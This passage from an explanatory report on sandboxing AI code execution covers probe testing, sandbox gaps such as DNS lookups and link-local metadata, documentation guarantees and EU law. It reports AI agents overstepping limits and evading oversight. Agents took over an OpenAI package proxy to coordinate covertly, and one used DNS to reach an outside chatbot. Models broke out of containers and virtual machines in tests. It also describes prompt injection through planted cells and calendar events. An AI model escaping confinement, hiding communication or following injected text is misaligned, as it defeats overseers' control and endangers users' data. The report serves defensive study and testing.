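The report opens with a line that reads "ACTIVE" or "NOT ACTIVE". "ACTIVE" means the sandbox's settings exist and an attempt to write outside the permitted folders failed. This is better evidence than the check behind GitLab's strict setting, which tests only whether a command with the right name exists. If the line reads "NOT ACTIVE", the flow probably ran without a sandbox, and the rest of the report describes an unprotected job.

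Of the fourteen checks that follow, some compare the runner's active settings with the intended ones, and others try to write to both permitted and protected folders. GitLab's default image runs as administrator, so the tester can attribute a refused write there to the sandbox rather than to ordinary file permissions. The network checks contact five domains, each in three ways.

| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Rule under test |
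|---|---|---|---|
| gitlab.com | Allowed | Allowed | Always allowed |
| registry.npmjs.org | Allowed | Allowed | On GitLab's recommended list |
| pypi.org | Blocked | Blocked | Recommended, but on the project's denylist |
| example.com | Allowed | Blocked | On the project's allowlist |
| httpbin.org | Blocked | Blocked | On no list |

The checks include two domains that should work in both modes, so a dead connection can't be mistaken for a strict sandbox. The result for example.com changes only when the mode changes, which links the result to the rule. All 14 checks gave the expected results in both modes on 16 October 2026. GitLab reran an updated version on 17 November, in flexible mode only, and all the results were again as expected.

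GitLab acknowledges several gaps. The proxy gives the same error for every blocked domain, so the error doesn't show which rule applied. The default image has no folder of SSH keys, so the probe can't test the rule against reading one. Traffic to the machine itself, private networks and link-local addresses bypasses the proxy, and the probe doesn't test it. This gap usually includes the metadata address on the large cloud platforms, because that address is usually link-local.

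Code in the sandbox also has access to credentials, including an access token belonging to the user who started the flow, a Git password and a service token, according to GitLab's security documentation. A sandbox can pass all 14 checks while these credentials remain available to the code running in it.

The probe has two further gaps. Its three network methods are all web requests, so it doesn't test whether a DNS lookup alone can get out. It also records the proxy's answers without checking whether the requests reach the destination server. Customers can partly fix the second gap, because GitLab lets them replace the five domains with their own and state the result they expect. If the shop adds a domain it controls and marks it as blocked, it can compare the report with its own server's log.

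### What other kinds of evidence support

Probes test only the cases somebody thought of. Reading the configuration can reveal some of the others. If an allowlist contains a forgotten file-storage service, a probe will reveal it only if the tester tries that service, but anyone who reads the list can see it. However, the configuration can't show that the rules are in force. For example, a GitLab project can have a correct network policy and still run its flows without a sandbox.

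A component that survives months of continuous fuzzing probably has few memory errors that generated inputs can trigger. But many broken guarantees don't cause the crashes that a fuzzer normally detects. Docker's proxy sent keys to the wrong server without crashing, so a fuzzer could have caught the error only if its test specified the correct server. A reader should also check that the fuzzing programs run, since Cloud Hypervisor's did not.

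A sandbox's history of reported flaws is better evidence about its maintainers than about its security. It shows how quickly they publish fixes and whether anyone is looking for flaws. An empty record can mean that nobody is looking, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov suspected of libkrun.

Outside audits matter most for claims that customers can't test, such as Microsoft's claim that a Hyper-V boundary surrounds each session. An auditor with access to the host can check this, but the public then has to trust the auditor and needs to know what the auditor saw and when. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens called OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their July incidents plausible, but said outsiders can't fully verify them without more detail, even though both companies had consulted independent security firms. He understands why a company might not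 publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but thinks that if more people look, more people will find problems.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. For example, in 2022 Bosamiya, Lim and Parno of Carnegie Mellon University published vWasm, a compiler that turns WebAssembly programs into machine code. They proved, with software checking each step, that the machine code stays inside its assigned memory whatever program is compiled. This removes the danger that a runtime translates a memory access wrongly.

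The theorem is about a mathematical model of the processor, so it doesn't rule out leaks through the timing of a real processor. It also doesn't cover the functions that the surrounding program provides to the guest, one of which could still open the wrong file. And it doesn't show that the translated program computes the right averages, which is a separate property and harder to prove.

### What 300 clean trials are worth

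Testers sometimes repeat a test many times and report no failures. Under the right conditions, readers can use that result to quantify the remaining risk.

Suppose the sandbox fails in a fraction p of all trials. It survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and it survives 300 independent trials with probability (1 − p)^300. If p is large, 300 clean trials would be a remarkable piece of luck. The tester can work out the value of p at which that luck would come up only 5% of the time:

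(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a tester runs about 300 trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation suits GitLab's fallback well because whether the sandbox starts may depend on which runner picks up the job. If the shop checks 300 randomly chosen jobs from last month and finds that the sandbox was active in all of them, it can be fairly confident that no more than 1% of that month's jobs ran without it. At 10,000 jobs a month, that could still be 100 jobs.

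The upper-bound formula doesn't suit a list of probes. If none of SandboxEval's 51 tests found a failure, the formula would give an upper bound of 5.7%. For GitLab's 14 checks, it would give 19%. Neither bound is meaningful, because people chose the probes rather than drawing them at random from everything hostile code might do. The probes also aren't independent. On Dyff, the eight communication tests mostly face the same network policy, so they succeed or fail together. Running one fixed probe 300 times against a fixed rule doesn't help, because the result is the same each time.

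Even properly random trials don't measure the risk from an attacker who adapts. Vercel's filter handled ordinary traffic correctly but leaked data when someone presented a specially made certificate. A random sample of requests would almost never include such a certificate, so the measured failure rate would be close to zero, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can present one every time. The adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences that Chhabra and colleagues describe exploit the same difference between random and deliberately chosen inputs.

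A capable agent can be this kind of opponent without anyone directing it. It reads the error, changes its approach and tries again. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach an outside chatbot.

The best way to test a sandbox against a model that might try to escape is to have another model try where escape does no harm. In SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a model gets a shell inside a container and is asked to retrieve a harmless file from the host. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that models succeeded in some of the 18 scenarios, always through known configuration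 mistakes or published flaws. They solved none of the scenarios that required attacking the kernel.

They also did better when the researchers let them work longer. A finding that "the model failed to escape" therefore means little without the model's name and budget, which belong in the tester's record next to the product version.

### Is a sandbox enough for a capable agent?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to avoid working on AI and says he is mostly assessing other people's arguments. He starts from the incident at OpenAI, where agents took over a package proxy, used it as a message board and divided up work among themselves.

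Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that the agents ran in separate sandboxes but could still leave instructions for one another in the shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He sees in this the two parts of a worm, a program that spreads by itself. One is text that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. He thinks all the ingredients for a worm would be present if email, chat or shared documents replaced the cache and people's personal assistants replaced the training runs. OpenAI has evidence that models will pass on such self-copying instructions, though Green says nobody has yet seen this happen outside a laboratory.

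Instructions can spread through an assistant's emails without breaking its virtual machine. An assistant that reads one email and sends another is using services its owner approved, so every guarantee about its sandbox may still hold, and no test of the sandbox would detect the spread.

OpenAI's case is arguably poor evidence against sandboxing, because the sandbox was badly built and badly run. Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that the incident "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". He sells development environments, but Green's account supports him. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent posting on the message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted only in early July, after the agents' traffic crashed the proxy, and then rebuilt the machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Better operators could have avoided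 these failures, and could have removed the shared message board by giving each agent its own package cache.

It is less clear now than it was in the spring how much protection good configuration gives. Schneier (2026) says bluntly in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that a VM won't work. He quotes a blog post from the security firm Trail of Bits, whose author let an OpenAI cybersecurity model try to break out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The author expected it to succeed, and how often and in what way it did so removed any doubt. Models in the Oxford tests had solved no kernel scenarios as recently as March, so such a result can go out of date within months.

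According to the post, the cause is the amount of software an agent can attack, including harmless-looking features such as a display. This criticism applies less to a microVM such as Firecracker, which leaves out most of those features, although two serious flaws appeared in Firecracker in 2026 as well.

A sandbox that sometimes fails can still be worth having, because it reduces the damage when it works. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. But Anthropic also writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. A sandbox can't limit the damage an agent does with access it was deliberately given, because that access is inside the boundary.

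The reply therefore works only for narrow tasks. Computing the shop's averages takes one table and a few libraries. In a fresh microVM with no network card, no credentials and no shared cache, the planted cell can still spoil the chart or mislead the model that reads the output, but the script has no other agent to write to. An assistant that also answers the shop's email is in the position Green describes. Its owner has to control what the email tool may send and to whom, and test those controls separately.

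## What should the documentation of a sandbox state?

The shop could test Anthropic's statement about outbound requests because the statement rules out an event. But the shop first had to decide whether a lookup counts as a request, which settings the statement covers, and where to look for evidence. A provider already knows the answers and could give them once for all its customers.

### Seven parts of a guarantee

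A guarantee that customers can use answers seven questions:

1. What can't happen?
2. Which code does this apply to, and under which settings?
3. What are the exceptions?
4. Which component enforces it, and where does that component run?
5. What happens if that component fails or can't start?
6. How can a customer test it?
7. From which version and date does it hold?

AWS originally described AgentCore's Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", which addressed little more than the first question and was wrong. Based on what outside researchers have since found, AWS could now write: "Since 15 April 2026, code in an interpreter set to Sandbox mode can't look up outside domain names and can connect only to S3. It can use S3 storage in any account whose owner permits it. You can test this by looking up a new name in a domain you control and checking that domain's name server."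 AWS would have to confirm that S3 is the only reachable service, because Gebala tried only three others. Only AWS could add where it enforces these limits and what happens if enforcement fails.

Documentation should explain what someone could do with each exception to the sandbox's isolation. AWS's later phrase "perform DNS resolution" did not explain this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is more helpful because it lets developers know what to check after a session. It warns that any option that permits outgoing traffic can still leak data the agent can read, and that any option with a writable project folder still lets the agent change the code there.

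The documentation can state where a control is enforced in a few words. The phrase "on the host, outside the virtual machine" is enough for customers to know that guest code with administrator rights can't simply switch the control off, and the provider can still change the software behind it. If nothing enforces a rule, the documentation should state that too. For example, Anthropic suggests that organisations add its example development container to their code repositories so that a whole team works in the same environment, but it calls this "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", because Claude Code also runs without the container.

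Users of installed software can answer the last question by checking the version number, but this is harder with hosted tools. Anthropic gives its hosted tool dated versions, such as `code_execution_20260521`, and customers choose one in each request. However, the version name doesn't identify the sandbox, since the two latest versions use the same runtime. A hosted provider should therefore date each statement in its documentation and keep a public list of changes to the isolation, so that customers can find out what applied on the day their code ran.

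### One statement for each boundary

| Boundary | Event to rule out | Exceptions to admit | Where the control should run | What a customer can try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest code and host | Code reads or changes anything that belongs to the host | Folders that the user shares on purpose | The host, or a separate guest kernel and its monitor | On their own machine, reading a marked file outside the shared folders |
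| One tenant and another | Code reads or changes another customer's files, memory or processes | Users of one account who share a sandbox; leaks through processor timing | The host and the software that assigns sandboxes | Searching one of their own sessions for a marked file from another |
| Guest code and the user's data and credentials | Code reads a file or key that the task didn't include | Temporary folders; credentials that a role supplies | The host's side of each shared folder, and a proxy outside the sandbox | Listing the files and environment variables that code can read |
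| Sandbox and outside world | Any message, including a lookup, reaches a machine that nobody approved | Approved services that can pass data on; the provider's internal services | The host or a separate gateway | Looking up a new name in a domain they own |

The documentation should state what happens when each boundary fails, because the protections can fail separately. In its default mode, mistral.rs can lose network isolation while keeping file isolation. If its documentation said only that the sandbox "degrades safely", a user would not know that the code might have internet access.

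Even documentation that makes all four statements well covers only the sandbox. A March post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) uses Willison's "lethal trifecta" to explain the risk that remains. An agent can leak data if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Users often combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session. Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a planted calendar event, a calendar server and a code tool on the user's machine.

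The customer table supplies two of those conditions, since it holds both private records and the planted cell. An email tool would supply the third. The sandbox provider can't know which other tools the shop will connect, but it can state that its network rules don't apply to them and list any tools that code in the sandbox can call directly.

### Information that providers often leave out

The documentation should state how the sandbox is meant to isolate code today and what the provider will do when it finds a flaw or changes the product.

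Customers of a hosted tool can't install its updates themselves, so the documentation should state how quickly the provider will install them. A promise to do so "promptly" is hard to test. The provider could instead promise to install a fix within seven days if the flaw lets guest code reach the host, and within 30 days for lesser flaws. It should also say whether fixes reach existing sandboxes, because restoring a snapshot can bring back an old library or guest kernel even if the host is up to date. For software that customers run themselves, such as the self-hosted version of e2b, the provider can promise only when it will release a fix, since customers have to install it.

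A provider that weakens a protection, or discovers that a statement in its documentation was false, should write to the affected customers. The AgentCore case showed that editing the documentation page isn't enough. The provider can record small changes in a dated list, and it may have to make an urgent repair before notifying customers.

The documentation should say whom to contact about a flaw and when someone who reports one can expect a reply and a decision. A contact address alone doesn't ensure a decision; BeyondTrust waited months for AWS's answer. The documentation should also say which tests customers may run without asking, since customers who are unsure about the rules may not test at all.

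Logs should help customers work out whether data left the sandbox. A useful log records each run, each connection or lookup (including refused ones), each use of a stored credential and each policy change. Docker's log left out the proxy's use of keys, so a developer couldn't tell from it which keys to replace. The software that writes the log must run outside the sandbox, or hostile code could edit the log. Logs can also hold sensitive data, such as a looked-up name that contains part of a customer record, so the documentation should state who can read the log and how long the provider keeps it.

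Finally, the documentation should state which settings the customer is responsible for. Anthropic does this clearly for Claude Code's cloud sessions. It manages the virtual machine and the default allowlist, but if an organisation sends its sessions to a self-hosted environment, that organisation's deployment becomes responsible for isolation, egress control and Git credentials. An organisation might self-host to gain control without realising that it has taken on all three responsibilities. For other settings, the documentation should give the default, say who can change it, and explain which guarantee no longer holds after the change.

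### What every reader should expect

Most customers don't need all of this. A use is high-risk if a single failure could do serious harm, such as when the code handles medical records or the agent runs unattended with keys to a live system. Calculating the shop's averages isn't high-risk if each task gets a fresh sandbox with no network, but it probably becomes high-risk if the assistant also answers the shop's email.

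| Subject | Every reader should expect | High-risk uses also need |
|---|---|---|
| Host and other tenants | The type of boundary, and what customers share | An outside audit, and the option of a dedicated machine |
| Network | Whether any message or lookup can leave, with exceptions | A log of every attempt |
| Files and credentials | What the code can read and change | A log of each use of a credential |
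| Lifetime and retention | When the sandbox ends, and how long each copy of the data lasts | A way to confirm deletion |
| Resource limits | The limits on time, memory and disk, and what happens at each | A guaranteed share of the machine, if delays would do harm |
| Failure | Whether code still runs without a protection | An alert, and evidence that the provider tests this |
| Settings | Each default, and who can change it | A way to stop users from loosening it |
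| Fixes | How they arrive | A deadline for each level of severity |
| Changes | A dated list, and a message if a guarantee turns out false | Advance notice before the provider weakens a protection |
| Reports | A contact, and the rules for testing | A deadline for a decision |

The second column needs only a sentence or two per row, which is short enough for a small provider to write and for developers to read. The provider has to know those answers anyway to run the service. The items in the third column are expensive to provide, especially the audit and the dedicated machine, so it's reasonable to offer them only to customers who pay for them.

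### Rewriting one sentence for the shop

Suppose the provider of the shop's hosted code tool writes only that code "runs in a secure, isolated environment". If its product worked as follows, the provider could replace that phrase with these statements. (The product and the figures are invented.)

1. These statements apply to the hosted code tool with its default settings, in all regions, from 1 December 2026.
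2. Each conversation gets a new virtual machine with its own kernel. Code in it can't read or change files on our servers or in another customer's virtual machine. Customers share processors, and we don't promise to prevent leaks through timing.
3. The virtual machine has no network card. Code can't send a message or a name lookup to another machine. Its one connection is a channel to our software on the same server, which delivers commands and files and collects results.
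4. Code can read the files you upload to that conversation and the software we installed. It works on copies, so it can't change your originals. We put no credentials in the virtual machine.
5. A script that runs for more than five minutes or exceeds 4 GB of memory ends with an error.
6. If we can't start the virtual machine with these restrictions, we return an error and don't run the code.
7. We delete the virtual machine one hour after its last use. Anything that a script printed stays in the conversation until you delete it.
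8. The model reads what scripts print, and it can pass that text to any other tool you connect. Our network restrictions don't cover those tools. Instructions hidden in a file may influence the model.
9. To test statement 3, run a script that looks up a new name in a domain you control. If your name server records the lookup, the statement is false, and we ask you to tell our security team.

The shop can try to disprove statements 3, 4 and 5 from its own account. It can test statement 2 only in part, by putting a marked file in one of its own sessions and looking for it in another. It cannot make the provider's virtual machines fail, so it has to take statement 6 on trust or rely on an auditor.

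Statement 8, the admitted limit, is the most useful one for this shop. Statement 3 rules out a script that sends the table to the address in the planted cell, but the shop's developer learns from statement 8 that an email tool would provide another way to send it. The developer can then leave the email tool out of this assistant or require a person to approve each message.

The employee who uploads the table will probably never see the provider's documentation, so the shop has to pass on the parts that matter to her, which are that scripts can read every file she attaches and that any rows they print stay in the conversation. She might then remove the email addresses before uploading the table, since they aren't needed to compute the averages.

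### The security target

Manufacturers have written documents of this kind for decades under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. To get a certificate, a manufacturer writes a "security target" for its product, and an independent laboratory evaluates the product against it.

The security target identifies the exact product and version. It lists the threats the product should counter and its assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as a trustworthy administrator. From these it derives security objectives and divides them between the product and the environment where the customer runs it. It then sets out detailed requirements and explains how the product meets each one.

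A sandbox's documentation could divide its objectives the same way, between the product and the customer's environment, so that its claims include what the customer must do. In AgentCore, for example, blocking outside lookups would be an objective for the product, and choosing a narrow role would be one for the customer's environment.

The weak point is that the manufacturer writes the target. It can exclude a threat by assuming, for example, that only trusted people will supply code, and still get a certificate for a product that would fail against hostile code. A buyer therefore has to read the assumptions as well as the certificate. Certificates also apply to a particular version, so they suit a virtual machine monitor much better than a hosted service that changes every week.

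Certification is voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires it. The EU has had its own scheme based on the Common Criteria since 2024, and the European Commission can make certification compulsory for some critical products.

### What European law requires

The closest legal precedent is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It binds companies that supply "products with digital elements" on the EU market, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its Annex II lists the information that must accompany each product. For a sandbox, the relevant items include:

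- a single point of contact for reporting vulnerabilities
- the intended purpose, the security environment that the manufacturer provides, and the product's security properties
- any known or foreseeable circumstance, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks
- the type of security support and the date on which it ends
- instructions for secure use, for installing security updates and for removing user data
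- an explanation of how changes to the product can affect the security of data
- for a product that others will build into their own, the information they need to comply with the Act themselves

This covers much of what a reader should expect, but it doesn't require statements precise enough to test. A manufacturer might argue that "secure and isolated" counts as information about security properties. The item on foreseeable circumstances looks harder to evade. If a company knows that its sandbox fails open on machines where the administrator has blocked namespaces, and that users may not notice, it seems the company would have to disclose this.

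Annex I of the Act sets requirements for the product and for how the manufacturer handles flaws. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes these requirements applicable, the product must have a secure default configuration and record relevant internal activity, and users must be able to turn the recording off. Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities "without delay", and once a fix is available they must publish each vulnerability's severity, its impact and the products affected. The Act doesn't set a number of days for a fix, so customers would still learn more if a provider stated its own deadline.

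It isn't clear whether a coding agent whose sandbox is off by default, or fails open by default, would count as secure by default under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, says that manufacturers must judge risks against the level of security the Act requires, and may not rely on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. That would weaken the argument that a sandbox should fail open for users' convenience. The guidance also says that manufacturers can't meet their duty to test by mechanically repeating the same tests, and must review whether new threats call for new ones. For sandboxes, more capable models would presumably count as a new threat.

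Annex II doesn't bind anyone yet. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and they will cover a product already on the market by then only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, including for products that were already on the market. ENISA's reporting platform has opened, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

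### Are hosted sandboxes covered?

According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 says that the Act covers a product only if users receive the software and run it on their side. Software that a provider runs remotely for its users usually falls outside the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the law.

On that reading, the Act probably covers coding agents and sandboxes that people install, such as Codex, Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes, if their makers supply them commercially in the EU. Free downloads aren't necessarily exempt, because the Act also covers software that a company uses to earn money from other services. It probably doesn't cover AgentCore or the hosted tools from Anthropic and OpenAI when customers reach them over the internet. If so, the maker of the product whose documentation failed most clearly would have no duty to supply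 the information in Annex II.

An exception applies to remote processing that an installed product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed. For example, if a company sells a desktop assistant and runs the assistant's scripts in sandboxes on its own servers, those sandboxes could fall under the Act as part of the desktop product. They probably wouldn't if the company bought the same service from an unrelated cloud provider, since the European Union excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

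Cloud services have their own law, Directive 2022/2555 (NIS 2), which requires medium-sized and larger providers in the EU to manage cybersecurity risks. It has no counterpart to Annex II, so customers of hosted sandboxes have to ask for these statements themselves, ideally in the contract.

The Act classes hypervisors and container runtimes, which some sandboxes use, as "important products", which face a tougher assessment before sale. According to Orrick, only a product's core function determines its class, so a coding agent with a virtual machine inside would presumably not be an important product. If the agent's maker builds in a free, open-source engine, the maker doesn't become responsible for the engine's own compliance but must exercise due diligence when choosing it.

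Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and OWASP, a non-profit software security group, is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for AI agents, published in December 2025, includes unexpected code execution. NIST has been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents, since 2025. Unlike the EU's Act, such guidance can apply equally to installed and hosted sandboxes.

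### The model as a reader

The model's input also includes information about the sandbox, in the form of a description of each tool. The model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to call and what code to write.

Describing a limit to a model helps it plan but does not enforce the limit. The latest version of Anthropic's hosted tool, `code_execution_20260521`, runs the same software as the previous version, `code_execution_20260120`. Only the tool's description changed, and it now includes the 90-second limit on each block of Python. In both versions, the runtime stops a block that takes longer and returns a timeout message. A Claude model using the older version learns of the limit when its script fails, while one using the newer version can save time by splitting a long calculation into shorter blocks beforehand.

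Sandboxes also need to return feedback to the model itself. In its description, Anthropic tells Claude to copy finished files into an output directory, but the service doesn't return to Claude the list of files it then collects. Anthropic therefore advises developers whose software depends on a file to have Claude list the directory in the same command, so that the script's output confirms the file is there.

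Descriptions matter more if the model has two places to run code, because Claude sometimes confuses them. A developer can create this situation by accident. Adding Anthropic's current web search or web fetch tool to a request also adds the hosted code environment, so an application with its own shell tool then has two. Anthropic advises developers to explain the difference in the system prompt. It suggests telling Claude when to use each environment, that files and variables don't carry over between them, and that it should pass results across explicitly.

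This confusion could become a security problem for the shop. Suppose its assistant has both the closed hosted container and a shell on an office computer with internet access. If Claude picks the wrong tool, it could process the customer table on the office computer, where a script can send data out. The suggested instructions make this mistake less likely, but to rule it out, the shop has to keep the table off that computer or remove the shell tool from conversations about customer data.

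Tool descriptions can also come from unknown third parties. In the Model Context Protocol, a server can attach annotations to its tools, including four yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a server gives no hints, each defaults to the worst case. The client, the software that connects the model to the server, might use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

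A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for developers, therefore warns that "Clients should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers." The project's March post distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint helps even if some servers get it wrong, but a protection that depends on a server's statement being true needs a contract, which the runtime or another control has to enforce. The project gives data theft as an example and assigns its prevention to network controls or sandboxing.

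Telling a model a rule doesn't enforce it, because the model receives the rule as text alongside everything else it reads. "Never send customer data outside the company" and the planted cell are both part of the same input, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow the rule. The model can also misjudge what counts as outside. Even an obedient model may load a compromised package, and the tool's description has no effect on what that package does. A virtual machine without a network card stops all of these in the same way, because it doesn't depend on how the model or the package behaves.

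Good descriptions are still useful because a model told that the network is closed can tell the user what is missing instead of repeatedly trying to download it. The shop's developer might write: "Scripts have no network connection and stop after five minutes. If a task needs more, tell the user and don't look for another way." The last instruction is only a request, and a capable agent may ignore it.

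A false description can itself cause harm. A model that is told it's in a sealed test when it has a live internet connection may treat a stranger's server as part of the exercise, much as Claude did in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Whenever the provider changes the sandbox, it should check both the description it gives the model and the documentation for people against the real settings.
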